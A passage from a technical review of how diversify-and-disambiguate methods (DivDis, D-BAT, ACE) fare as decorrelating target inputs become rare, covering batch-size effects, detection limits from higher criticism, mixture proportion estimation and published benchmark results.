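Suppose the user knows the true mix rate and sets ACE's lower bound to 0.01. The default version then selects no images, because 64 × 0.01 = 0.64 rounds down to 0, even without the split between the two directions of disagreement. This leaves only ordinary training on the source labels.

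The group-aggregated version has the opposite problem because it rounds 0.64 up to 1. ACE therefore selects one image from every batch, including the 53% of batches with no decorrelating image. In those batches, it trains the heads to disagree about an image on which the concepts agree. The disagreement loss is an average over the selected images, so a single wrong image gets full weight.

ACE can assign wrong pseudo-labels even when the heads already match the true concepts, although its loss is supposed to be zero in that case. The proof by Daniels and colleagues assumes that ACE ranks the whole target set together, which they say avoids complications with batch sizing. In practice, the number of decorrelating images varies between batches, so a bound that holds for the pool will fail in many batches. At r = 0.1 with a bound of 0.1, the aggregated version selects seven images, but 54% of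 batches contain fewer than seven decorrelating ones. About 18% of the pseudo-labels would be wrong even if the heads ranked every image perfectly.

Ranking more images together reduces the problem. The table below assumes perfect ranking, with both the true mix rate and the lower bound at 0.01.

| Target images ranked together | Images selected | Chance of no decorrelating image | Selected images that are not decorrelating |
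|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 640 | 7 | 0.2% | 19% |
| 6,400 | 64 | Close to 0 | 5% |

Larger batches need more memory, but Daniels and colleagues found a way around this in a separate experiment with language models. They first computed the outputs for a whole batch without storing what the gradients require. They then went through the batch in small pieces, recomputed each piece with gradients, substituted the new outputs for the old ones, and calculated the loss on the full batch. The same procedure would let ACE rank thousands of images together, but it would require an extra pass through the network.

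Another option is to rank the entire pool periodically and select images from that ranking. Kong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diversify and Conquer*, do something similar for a related problem. They keep a disagreement score for every unlabelled image, update it as a moving average, and set their cut-off using the scores of the whole pool. The drawback for ACE would be that an image the heads wrongly rank near the top would repeatedly receive the same false pseudo-label until the next ranking.

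Neither remedy does much for DivDis or D-BAT, whose problem at low mix rates does not come from batch size.

### When most disagreements are mistakes

Perfect ranking is a generous assumption, since real heads sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that two heads differ on 90% of decorrelating inputs and, by error, on 2% of the others. The share of their disagreements that are real is

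$$\frac{0.9\,r}{0.9\,r + 0.02\,(1-r)}$$

In a pool of 10,000 inputs, this works out as follows:

| Mix rate | Real disagreements | Mistaken disagreements | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.001 | 9 | 200 | 4% |

The heads are equally good in all three rows. For at least half of the disagreements to be real, the error rate on ordinary inputs must be at most 10% at r = 0.1, 0.9% at r = 0.01 and 0.09% at r = 0.001. A 2% error rate is fairly optimistic. If one head classified backgrounds perfectly and the other got the bird wrong on 5% of images, only 16% of their disagreements at r = 0.01 would be real.

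ACE uses only the strongest disagreements, which helps if the heads are less confident when they are mistaken, but they may not be. Kong and colleagues point out that deep networks are often confident in wrong predictions, and that training on those predictions reinforces the errors. A person who labels disagreements to choose a head would also be labelling mostly mistakes.

Kong and colleagues provide some evidence that disagreement picks out unusual inputs. Their unlabelled images include *outliers*, images from classes that do not appear in the labelled data. They train ten heads on a shared network with a mutual-information loss much like the one in DivDis, and treat an image as a likely outlier if the heads' predictions for it differ. In one test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the labelled data covered 50 classes and the other 50 were outliers. The heads alone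 reached 41.5% balanced accuracy, which is the share of each class's images identified correctly, averaged over the known classes and one combined outlier class. Adding the mutual-information loss raised this to 54.9%, and the complete method reached 63.3%. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 50.1%, 62.8% and 74.3%.

This is encouraging for the general idea, but it provides little evidence about rare inputs. In the main tests, between a third and four fifths of the classes were unknown. Balanced accuracy also does not reveal the base-rate problem, because recall for outliers does not depend on how many ordinary images the method mistakes for outliers. The test inputs also differ from cases like a landbird on a lake, where the class and background are both familiar and only the combination is new.

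Kong and colleagues also report a limitation that matches the analysis of DivDis above. The mutual-information loss pushes the heads apart "indiscriminately" on both outliers and ordinary images, which can make the model unstable when there are few classes. They saw this on CIFAR-10 with six known classes, and the tasks here have only two. As a partial safeguard, they let this loss update only the heads, not the shared network.

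### Detecting a rare group without finding its members

Even if most individual disagreements are mistakes, their total might show that the pool contains decorrelating inputs. The heads in the example would disagree on 2% of inputs at r = 0 and on 2.088% at r = 0.001. With about 100,000 inputs, this difference would be two standard errors, so someone who knew the 2% exactly could begin to tell the two cases apart. They still wouldn't know which 90 of the roughly 2,090 disagreements were real.

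Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study how to detect whether a small fraction of n independent scores comes from a different distribution than the others. Ordinary scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the unusual ones, if any, follow a normal distribution with a higher mean μ. Here, a score could measure how strongly the heads disagree on an input, and the fraction of unusual scores would be the mix rate.

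Their test, *higher criticism*, builds on a suggestion by the statistician John Tukey. For each cut-off, it compares the fraction of scores above the cut-off with the fraction α that would be there if all scores were ordinary. It then takes the largest standardised excess:

$$\mathrm{HC} = \max_{0<\alpha\le\alpha_0} \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\big(\text{fraction of scores above the cut-off} - \alpha\big)}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

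Here $\alpha_0$ is the largest α that the test considers, often 1/2. The test needs neither the fraction nor μ as an input.

In one simulation, Donoho and Jin drew a million scores and replaced 1,000 of them (a mix rate of 0.001) with scores from a distribution with mean 2.04. They repeated the simulation with a mean of 2 in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2015) and found that the test clearly separated pools with and without the replacement scores.

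If a million ordinary scores follow a standard normal distribution, about 1,350 should exceed 3, with a standard deviation of 37. Replacing 1,000 of them with scores from the rare group raises the count to about 1,517, which is 4.5 standard deviations above the expected number. But only about 170 of those 1,517 belong to the rare group. Raising the cut-off to 4 leaves about 32 ordinary scores and 25 from the rare group, so more than half of the selected scores are still ordinary, and about 975 of the 1,000 rare ones are missed.

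The general result describes how large μ has to be as n grows. Write the mix rate as $r = n^{-\beta}$, with β between 1/2 and 1, and the mean as $\mu = \sqrt{2 s \ln n}$. (Donoho and Jin call the second quantity r instead of s.) Detection is possible when s exceeds the *detection boundary*

$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12, & \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34 \\ \big(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\big)^2, & \tfrac34 < \beta < 1 \end{cases}$$

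Above the boundary, the error rates of both the best test and higher criticism go to zero as n grows. Below it, no test does meaningfully better than guessing.

Picking out most members with few mistakes requires the stricter condition s > β. Roughly $n^{1-q}$ ordinary scores exceed a cut-off of $\sqrt{2q\ln n}$, so q must be greater than β to keep them from outnumbering the $n^{1-\beta}$ members of the rare group. The cut-off must also stay below μ, or it would exclude most of the group. For 100 decorrelating inputs in a million, these formulas give a required separation of about 2.1 standard deviations for detection and 4.3 for picking out the members.

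These are limits for very large n, and Donoho and Jin warn that close to the boundary, samples may have to be enormous. In one of their calculations, with β = 0.5 and s = 0.05, the expected excess was slightly below the approximate critical value even with ten billion scores.

More inputs help with detection, but if the scoring method is fixed, they do not make any single input easier to classify. The odds that an input is decorrelating depend on its score, the mix rate and the separation. At r = 0.01 and a separation of 2, a cut-off of 3.4 finds 8% of the decorrelating inputs, and 71% of the inputs it selects are decorrelating. At a separation of 5, the same cut-off finds 95% of them, and 97% of the inputs it selects are decorrelating. A training method that learns from individual inputs therefore needs heads or features that separate the rare group well, and more inputs help it only if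 they lead to better features.

### What carries over to trained heads

The difference between detecting a group and finding its members follows from base rates, so it should also apply to disagreement between trained heads. The exact boundary probably does not apply, because it depends on assumptions that do not hold for trained heads.

The most serious problem is that higher criticism, in its standard form, requires a known distribution of ordinary scores. Here that means knowing how often the heads disagree on target images where bird and background match. Held-out source images give an estimate, because under a complete spurious correlation every disagreement on them is a mistake. But a new camera or different weather could raise the error rate on ordinary target images from 2% to 2.1%. This 0.1-point increase is larger than the 0.088 points that decorrelating inputs contribute at r =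 0.001, and no amount of unlabelled data would show which of the two had caused a rise in disagreement.

Donoho and Jin discuss the same difficulty in gene data, where the scores of unaffected genes often do not follow the textbook distribution. They correct for it by subtracting the mean of all the scores and dividing by their standard deviation. This works if ordinary scores are approximately normal, but disagreement probabilities tend to cluster near zero with a long tail. The tests in Arias-Castro and Wang's *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) do not require the distribution of ordinary scores to be known, but they assume it is symmetric, which disagreement scores have no obvious reason to be.

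It is also doubtful that the disagreement scores are independent, because they all come from the same two heads. A single error about, say, reflections on water would change the scores of thousands of images together. Donoho and Jin note that the basic test can perform poorly when scores are strongly correlated, although a modified version can exploit the correlations if they are known.

Finally, the theory takes the scores as given, while a disagreement loss trains the heads to disagree on the target pool. After enough training with DivDis or D-BAT, the heads would disagree even on a pool without any decorrelating inputs. Testing on held-out target inputs removes some of this bias, but the heads may have learned to disagree about a whole type of image, and they would then disagree on held-out images of that type too.

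### Estimating the mix rate from unlabelled data

A related line of work, *mixture proportion estimation*, does not assume normal distributions. Let h be the density of target inputs on which the concepts agree, g the density of decorrelating inputs, and f the density of the whole pool, so that

$$f(x) = (1-r)\,h(x) + r\,g(x)$$

The analyst has samples from f and h and knows nothing about g. The source data could serve as the sample from h if ordinary inputs look the same in both pools.

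Without further assumptions, these two samples do not determine r. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 target images are decorrelating. The samples fit two descriptions of the pool equally well: 9,900 ordinary images and an unknown group of the 100 decorrelating ones, or 9,500 ordinary images and an unknown group of 500 that contains the 100 decorrelating images and 400 ordinary ones. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) gives the general form of these alternatives.

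The usual solution is a condition that Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2010, *irreducibility*, which says that the unknown group is not itself a mixture containing some of the ordinary distribution. This rules out the group of 500. The true mix rate is then the smallest one that fits the data, and the formula in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) for the largest possible ordinary share gives it as

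$$r_{\min} = 1 - \inf_x \frac{f(x)}{h(x)} = r\Big(1 - \inf_x \frac{g(x)}{h(x)}\Big)$$

where x ranges over inputs that can occur under h. The estimate is correct if some kind of ordinary input is never, or almost never, decorrelating. The two groups do not need to be completely separate. According to *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013), irreducibility holds for two normal distributions with different means, provided that the ordinary one is at least as spread out as the other.

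The condition seems reasonable for images in which the bird is clearly visible, because a clear picture of a waterbird on a lake is never decorrelating. But the condition can fail once a network has reduced each image to a few features. If the network has learned only backgrounds, and water is as common among decorrelating images as among ordinary ones, the network cannot tell the two groups apart. The ratio g/h is then 1 everywhere and the estimated mix rate is 0. The estimate can detect decorrelating images only if the network has already learned a feature that separates the concepts, which the diversify stage was meant to provide.

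An estimate that is too low is safe for ACE, which needs a lower bound on the mix rate. Ordinary differences between source and target data make the estimate too high. If waterbirds on lakes are half as common in the target data as in the source data, f/h is 0.5 for those images, and the estimate is at least 0.5 even when the true mix rate is 0. A user who entered that figure in ACE would force the heads to disagree on ordinary images.

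Much also depends on the clean sample of ordinary inputs. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) studies the more general problem of splitting several unlabelled mixtures into their components, and notes that for two components, irreducibility in one direction alone is not enough. This could matter if the source data contained a few unnoticed exceptions.

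### Whether rare inputs form a cluster

ACE assumes that there are gaps between concepts. This is a version of the *cluster assumption*, which is common in methods that train models on their own predictions. Under the cluster assumption, inputs form clusters, members of a cluster share a class, and few inputs lie between classes.

The simplest dataset in the ACE experiments was built to have this structure. In the original version, from the DivDis paper, points fill the four quadrants of a square evenly. Daniels and colleagues replaced them with a tight cluster in the middle of each quadrant (standard deviation 0.01) to make the data more like features with gaps between them. This is a fair test of a method that assumes gaps, but the result does not show how often real concepts have them.

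Rarity makes the assumption harder to use even where it is true. In the earlier example of 1,000 Waterbirds images at r = 0.01, only about two show waterbirds on land, which is hardly a cluster. A region with so few images also has low density, so the method barely penalises a boundary that cuts through the rare group. It could just as well treat the eight or so landbirds on water as the edge of the much larger cluster of waterbirds on lakes. A larger pool helps with this, even at the same mix rate. A million images would include about 8,000 landbirds on water, enough to show a gap if there is one.

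The gap may also come from the network's earlier training. A network already trained on other images to distinguish many kinds of animals and scenes could represent bird and background separately before it processes any target data. Even a single landbird on a lake would then fall on the landbird side of one gap and the water side of another.

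## Experiments that vary the mix rate for the two earliest methods

If the analysis of the losses is right, DivDis should work best when about half of the target inputs are decorrelating, and D-BAT when all of them are. Both should get worse as decorrelating inputs become rare. The experiments in the two 2022 papers that introduced these methods weren't designed to test this. Most used one or two fixed target sets, so each result gives the accuracy at a single mix rate, usually r = 0.5 or higher. Benoit and colleagues measured accuracy at more mix rates a year later.

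### The 2022 results as single points

Lee and colleagues removed the exceptions from the source data of three benchmarks and used the original validation sets as target data. For CelebA they made four versions, each with a different pair of facial attributes, none of which is the hair colour and gender pair described earlier. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Intended concept | Shortcut | Ordinary training | DivDis |
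|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | Bird | Background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| CelebA-CC-1 | Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| CelebA-CC-2 | Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| CelebA-CC-3 | Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| CelebA-CC-4 | Heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI-CC | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 22.8% | 71.5% |

Only the Waterbirds result has a clear place on the curve, at r = 0.5, which is exactly where the DivDis loss is proper. The CelebA mix rates are those found in the validation photographs, and Lee and colleagues do not list them. In MultiNLI-CC, the label has three values (entailment, neutral and contradiction) and the shortcut has two, so the definition of r for a pair of concepts does not apply directly.

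The gain on Waterbirds-CC seems to come from disagreement on the target data. When Lee and colleagues trained two models independently and chose between them with the disambiguate stage, worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%. The label-frequency term mattered less, since DivDis without it still reached 77.5%.

DivDis did worse than ordinary training on one of the six datasets, CelebA-CC-3. Group DRO (Sagawa et al.), which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, reached 83.7% on that dataset. Ordinary training already did fairly well on this pair, so the shortcut was probably weak, and making the two heads differ may not have helped much.

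Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT mainly on three datasets of composite images. In the first, each handwritten digit has its own colour in the source data, and the task is to recognise the digit. The other two join a handwritten 0 or 1 to a second picture, and the task is to classify that picture as a coat or a dress (MNIST-Fashion) or as a car or a truck (MNIST-CIFAR). They also used the original Waterbirds, including its exceptions. The table gives test accuracy for the better of the two models. The mix rates were worked out from the descriptions of the target data.

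| Source data | Target data | Mix rate | Ordinary training | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Digits in random colours | About 0.9 | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| MNIST-Fashion | Random pairings | 0.5 | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Random pairings | 0.5 | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds (95% correlated) | Balanced validation set | 0.5 | 86.0% | 88.7% |

The mix rate is about 0.9 for the coloured digits because a colour chosen at random from the ten matches the digit about a tenth of the time. The gain on Waterbirds is small, but ordinary training had about 240 labelled exceptions to learn from, so this row provides little evidence about complete spurious correlations.

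D-BAT did well on MNIST-Fashion at r = 0.5, even though its loss is lowest only when the models disagree on every target image. The weight on the loss is a likely reason. Pagliardini and colleagues used weights between 1 and 0.000001, a wider range than Daniels and colleagues attribute to them, and settled on 0.0001 for Waterbirds. DivDis used a weight of 10 on its mutual-information term for Waterbirds-CC. The two losses have different scales, so the weights are not directly comparable, but one would expect a gap this large if the D-BAT loss conflicts with the true concepts at r = 0.5 and the DivDis loss does not.

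Pagliardini and colleagues also tried target data that contained none of the categories in the test set. For MNIST-CIFAR, they paired the digits with frogs, cats and other things besides cars and trucks. The mix rate is undefined here, because a frog has no correct label under the intended concept. D-BAT reached 89.0% on MNIST-Fashion but only 58.0% on MNIST-CIFAR. Target data without valid labels can help the second model find the intended feature, but how much it helps varies a lot between datasets.

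### Tracing the curve

Benoit and colleagues ran the most direct test of the mix rate. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on source data from MNIST-CIFAR and MNIST-Fashion in which the digit always matched the vehicle or garment. The target data had equal numbers of 0s and 1s and of the two kinds of picture. They paired a chosen fraction as in the source data and the rest the opposite way. At r = 0.1, for example, one MNIST-CIFAR image in ten had a 0 with a truck or a 1 with a car.

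The experiments varied the spurious ratio from 0 to 1 for D-BAT, DivDis and the sequential version of DivDis. The test images were new and always balanced, and an oracle picked the better head.

On both datasets, D-BAT did best at r = 1 and both versions of DivDis did best at r = 0.5, which matches the theory. At other values of r, accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower. Lee and colleagues had reported a little over 75% accuracy for DivDis on MNIST-CIFAR with balanced target data, where chance is 50%, so a drop that large would remove roughly all of the method's benefit.

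Benoit and colleagues discuss the curve below r = 0.5 only in general terms. All of the methods have increasing difficulty using the intended feature as the target data become more like the source data, but the paper does not identify a mix rate at which they stop being useful. The mix rate at which a method does best is also not the minimum it requires, since a method that does best at r = 0.5 could still be worth using at r = 0.2, depending on how steeply the curve falls.

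They then tried a more realistic dataset, the version of CelebA-CC in which hair colour is the intended concept and gender is the shortcut. They tested only three mix rates and reported average test accuracy:

| Mix rate of the target data | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

D-BAT again did best at r = 1 and sequential DivDis at r = 0.5. The differences exceed the reported standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.6 points but are far smaller than on the composite images. Moving D-BAT from r = 1 to r = 0.5 lowered its score by 1.8 points, and moving sequential DivDis from 0.5 to 1 lowered its score by 1.3. Even at r = 1, supposedly the wrong mix rate for it, sequential DivDis did as well as D-BAT. Having any decorrelating inputs at all made a much bigger difference, of 8 to 13 points.

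Class imbalance might explain why DivDis lost so little at r = 1. If Benoit and colleagues kept the groups' natural proportions, hair colour and gender were almost independent there, as in the CelebA data of Daniels and colleagues. Losses could also have been larger in the smallest group, blond men, without much effect on average accuracy.

The table has no measurements between r = 0 and r = 0.5, the range that matters for rare inputs. Sequential DivDis gains 12.9 points of accuracy over that range. Rare decorrelating inputs would be very useful if most of the gain came by r = 0.05, but nearly useless if most of it came after r = 0.3, and the three measurements fit either case. Daniels and colleagues later tested both methods at r = 0.1 and 0.25 in their 2025 comparison with ACE.

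The composite-image experiments also cannot separate the effect of the fraction of decorrelating images from the effect of their number. Benoit and colleagues changed r by pairing the same stock of pictures differently, so the number of decorrelating images changed with the fraction. When accuracy drops at low r, the loss may be pulling the heads towards the wrong rules, or the network may have too few examples of a 0 with a truck. An experiment could test this by keeping 100 decorrelating images and adding 100, 900 or 9,900 ordinary ones, which gives mix rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. If accuracy stayed high, that would show that the number matters rather than the fraction. Neither of the 2022 papers makes this comparison.

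### Loss weights and extra heads

The sweeps on composite images used large weights on the disagreement loss, 5 for D-BAT and 50 for both versions of DivDis. Benoit and colleagues chose these weights to see what happens when training fully optimises disagreement. Such large weights might seem unfair to the methods, since a smaller weight would do less damage when the mix rate is wrong.

They repeated the MNIST-CIFAR experiment with a range of weights, and larger weights generally gave better accuracy. The pattern barely changed when they picked the best weight separately for each mix rate, using labelled validation images in which digit and vehicle were unrelated. D-BAT was still best at r = 1 and DivDis at r = 0.5. This tuning was generous, because someone with rare decorrelating inputs would not normally have a balanced set of labelled ones to tune on.

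The result is a little surprising because, in the two-dimensional example, a weight small enough to keep the source labels correct would lead to the true boundary at any mix rate above zero. The difference probably arises because a straight line can deviate from the shortcut in very few ways. In a neural network, a small weight may leave both heads relying on the digit, which is much easier to learn than the vehicle, while a large weight can make one of them misclassify ordinary target images. A weight between these extremes may be useful at low r, but none of those tried in tuning made up for the wrong mix rate.

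Lee and colleagues suggest tuning DivDis with source labels alone. In their test on the original Waterbirds data, where the target data was balanced, settings that gave high average accuracy on held-out source images also tended to give high worst-group accuracy on the target distribution. This approach looks risky at a low mix rate. Two heads that both classify by background can have nearly perfect source accuracy, so tuning this way could favour loss weights that are too small to have any effect.

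Adding heads did not help either. On MNIST-CIFAR, Benoit and colleagues found that extra heads did not make up for an unsuitable mix rate. On Waterbirds-CC, they tried up to five heads with the second-best network for each method. The best D-BAT model stayed at 57.1% worst-group accuracy, because the third, fourth and fifth models each scored only about 45%. DivDis went from 49.4% with two heads to 48.4% with five, a change well within the noise.

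DivDis got worse when Benoit and colleagues trained it with many more heads, up to 64. Their preliminary explanation is that the disagreement loss averages over all pairs of heads. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so two heads that have learned the same rule add very little to the loss. They suggest that penalising only the most similar pair might work better.

More heads can help when the data contain more concepts. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on collages of four pictures. Each picture predicted the label in the source data, but the four were unrelated to one another in the target data. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on the house-number picture from 66.5% to 75.1%, and on the clothing picture from 62.5% to 66.1%. But the target data were rich in decorrelating inputs. Any two of the four concepts disagreed on half of the target inputs, and at least one pair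 disagreed on seven out of eight.

Benoit and colleagues propose two other remedies. One is to collect target data with a suitable mix rate, which isn't much use when decorrelating inputs are rare. The other is to combine the two disagreement losses in proportions based on an estimate of the mix rate. The mix rate is hard to estimate, and a combination would mainly suit mix rates between 0.5 and 1, because below 0.5, with balanced classes, both losses favour more disagreement than the true concepts have.

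### Architecture and pretraining

Even with a suitable mix rate, the choice of network can determine whether a method works at all. Benoit and colleagues tested both methods on Waterbirds-CC with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining, using the standard balanced target data. Pretraining means earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, either with its labels (supervised) or without them (self-supervised). ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives worst-group accuracy for six of the ten combinations.

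| Network | Ordinary training | D-BAT, second model | DivDis, best head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| ViT-B/16, self-supervised (MAE) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ViT-B/16, self-supervised (DINO) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |

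The target data are the same in every row, yet DivDis ranges from 11.2% to 70.5%. Its best network beat the second-best by 21 points, and for D-BAT the gap was about 10 points. (The 70.5% is lower than the 82.4% in the original DivDis paper, perhaps because Benoit and colleagues switched off data augmentation and used a different copy of Waterbirds.)

There was no reliable way to predict the best network. The MAE version had the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning, but it was far from the best here. Supervised ResNet-50 performed best on Waterbirds-CC, and supervised ViT-B/16 performed best on Office-Home, a dataset of images of 65 kinds of everyday objects in different styles. This sensitivity to the choice of network is also a practical problem, because a user with only a few labelled decorrelating inputs would struggle to compare ten networks.

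A further experiment suggests that D-BAT and DivDis perform poorly without suitable pretraining. Benoit and colleagues divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two arbitrary groups of five and added a shortcut that a ResNet-18 learns easily. CIFAR-10 photographs are harder to tell apart than coats and dresses. With balanced target data and no pretraining, D-BAT scored 60.1% and DivDis 57.3%, not much better than guessing.

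The heads had still found regular patterns that networks learn easily, though not the ones people had in mind. To check that the heads' labels weren't random, Benoit and colleagues trained two new networks on a head's labels, from different starting points, and measured how often the two agreed on unseen images. They agreed on 82% of images for D-BAT heads and 81% for DivDis heads, compared with 83% for the intended labels and 63% for random ones. A higher mix rate would rule out some of these patterns, but it would not favor the intended pattern over the others that remain.

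### Why the required mix rate depends on the model

The mix rate is defined for a pair of concepts, one of which depends on the network. If two networks learn different shortcuts from the same source data, the same target images can have a different mix rate for each.

Benoit and colleagues built a case where this happens. They again divided CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes, and they chose two shortcuts that are meaningless to people. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network without any built-in structure for images, tends to learn one of them, and a ResNet-18 tends to learn the other. The source data were about 12,000 images on which both shortcuts matched the intended label. They then assembled two target sets of about 24,000 images each and ran D-BAT:

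| Target set | Mix rate for the MLP's shortcut | Mix rate for the ResNet's shortcut | MLP accuracy | ResNet-18 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The MLP appears much better than the ResNet with set A and much worse with set B. As the mix shifted from one set to the other, the result changed roughly linearly. The effect was weaker when a vision transformer replaced the MLP. The transformer scored 76.4% on its favourable set and 68.1% on the other.

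This is an artificial construction, which Benoit and colleagues compare to an adversarial attack. They tested it only with D-BAT and only at mix rates of 0.5 or higher, but the basic point should also hold at lower rates. Suppose 1% of target images show a bird on the wrong background, while 20% have lighting that doesn't match the label as it did in the source data. Then r is 0.01 for a network whose shortcut is the background and 0.2 for one whose shortcut is the lighting. A user who measured only the first rate would not know how difficult the problem is for the second network.

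Pretraining that already separates bird from background could also lower the mix rate a method needs. The Waterbirds-CC results make this plausible, but they are all at one mix rate. The full sweeps used LeNet, which is tiny by current standards, so it is unclear how much of the poor performance at low mix rates would remain with a good pretrained network. Image models newer than those in the table might do better still.

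### When source and target data are easy to tell apart

Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT's second model may learn to detect the target data instead of a new feature. This limitation matters more as r falls. With the 99% probabilities assumed earlier, a model that has learned the bird has a D-BAT loss of 1.97 at r = 0.5 and 3.88 at r = 0.01. A model that detects the target data and reverses its answers on all target images has a loss of 0.02 at every mix rate. The difference in loss between the two models therefore almost doubles between r = 0.5 and r = 0.01.

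The weights that Pagliardini and colleagues chose fit this account. They found that larger networks needed smaller weights, which they attribute to larger networks more easily finding shortcuts for disagreeing on the target data. They also preferred smaller weights when the target distribution was close to the source distribution, because strong disagreement could then make the second model misclassify images that the first model classifies correctly. A target set with few decorrelating inputs is close to the source data in this sense. The lowest weight they selected, 0.000001, was for a ResNet-50 on Camelyon17, a set of hospital tissue images.

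If natural decorrelating inputs are scarce, one might try to make them. Pagliardini and colleagues did this by searching near each source point for a small change that would make the two models disagree. The method worked for a two-dimensional example. It did not work for deep networks trained on images, because these networks are so sensitive to tiny pixel changes that some perturbation almost always produces disagreement. The models can then satisfy the loss on the altered images without learning a different feature of the originals.

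## Experiments with a method designed for rare disagreement

Benoit and colleagues measured no mix rates between 0 and 0.5 on photographs. Aligned AI, the company behind ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), had already published HappyFaces, a benchmark for the lower part of that range, in 2022. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes it.

Each HappyFaces image shows a face, smiling or not, with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always have "HAPPY" and non-smiling faces always have "SAD". The unlabelled images include all four combinations, so some are decorrelating, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". A validation set has equal numbers of the four combinations, and Aligned AI held back a test set with a similar mix.

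An entrant trains on the labelled and unlabelled images and submits two classifiers, one for the word and one for the expression. Training must not use information about which combination an unlabelled image belongs to. The score is the accuracy of the two classifiers, averaged over the four combinations. Two copies of the word classifier would score 0.75, so only scores above that are meaningful.

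Aligned AI set two targets that favor methods needing few decorrelating images. The first is the lowest mix rate at which each classifier is more than 90% accurate, and the second is the average score over mix rates from 0 to 30%.

Aligned AI compared DivDis with two versions of its own unpublished method, "extrapolate", which was presumably an early form of ACE. One version was tuned for low mix rates. The best results were a score of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an average score of 0.903 across mix rates from 0 to 30%.

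The first result is impressive for 2022, since the DivDis loss is a poor fit for r = 0.1. The average is less informative about rarer inputs. If both figures come from the same version and its score stayed at 0.925 from 10% to 30%, it must have averaged 0.86 below 10%. If it instead averaged 0.96 from 10% to 30%, its average below 10% was only 0.79, not much better than two copies of the word classifier. So the published figures don't show whether the method works at a mix rate of 3% or does almost nothing there.

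### Clustering, cropping and a harder feature

One commenter on the benchmark argued that it was a clustering problem and had little to do with unfamiliar inputs. Their simple solution was to sort the unlabelled images into four clusters. Two of these match the labelled data, smiling faces with "HAPPY" (A) and unsmiling faces with "SAD" (B), and the other two (C and D) are the mixed cases. Grouping A with C and B with D gives one classifier, and grouping A with D and B with C gives another. One of them classifies images by expression and the other by word.

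The commenter did not expect this to win, because the clustering step ignores the labels. Clustering would also get harder as the mix rate falls. In a pool of 1,000 images with balanced combinations, C and D would have 50 images each at r = 0.1, compared with 450 each for A and B. At r = 0.01, C and D would have five each, and a clustering algorithm could easily treat those as outliers within the larger clusters. The commenter added that if clustering failed on the benchmark, two classifiers might not be enough to cover every way the features could split.

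Commenters also discussed a way to cheat. Because the word and the face are in different parts of the image, an entrant could train a word classifier on the lower part and a face classifier on the upper part. The commenters agreed that this would break the rules, since it uses a person's knowledge of what the two features are. But one pointed out that a company buying such a system would want its engineers to use this kind of knowledge. Aligned AI replied that HappyFaces was meant as a toy model of automatic monitoring, which would run on top of a system built by engineers who know the subject.

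The cropping problem also suggests that HappyFaces is fairly easy for this kind of task. Printed words look nothing like facial expressions and don't overlap much with them. Hair colour and gender, the pair in CelebA-CC, are much harder to separate in the pixels.

The comments include a proposal for a public competition and advice to run it at mix rates of 0.5 and 0.1. The competition that followed, EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023), used only 0.5. Its main dataset, human_age, has photographs of young and old people with the word "young" or "old" printed on them. The word matches the face in all 20,000 labelled images. The unlabelled images, about 70,000 in total, are split equally among the four combinations of word and age.

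EffiSciences reported that DivDis reached 64% accuracy on the unlabelled images after training on a subset of human_age. A classifier that used only the word would get 50%. On human_hair, an easier practice dataset where the task is to classify hair colour, DivDis reached 97%. The human_age result is poor even though half of the dataset's unlabelled images are decorrelating, the mix rate that suits DivDis best. A method can therefore fail at any mix rate if the feature is hard to learn, and a good score at r = 0.1 on an easy feature may not carry over to a hard one.

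The competition also shows how hard it is to keep human knowledge out of such a test. Entrants could not label images by hand, but they could use networks pretrained on ImageNet. A commenter on EffiSciences' announcement asked whether picking out the activations in such a network that respond to faces and not to text would count as hand labelling. Entrants could also submit to the public leaderboard several times and so learn which of their candidate concepts was the intended one.

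### The 2025 comparison

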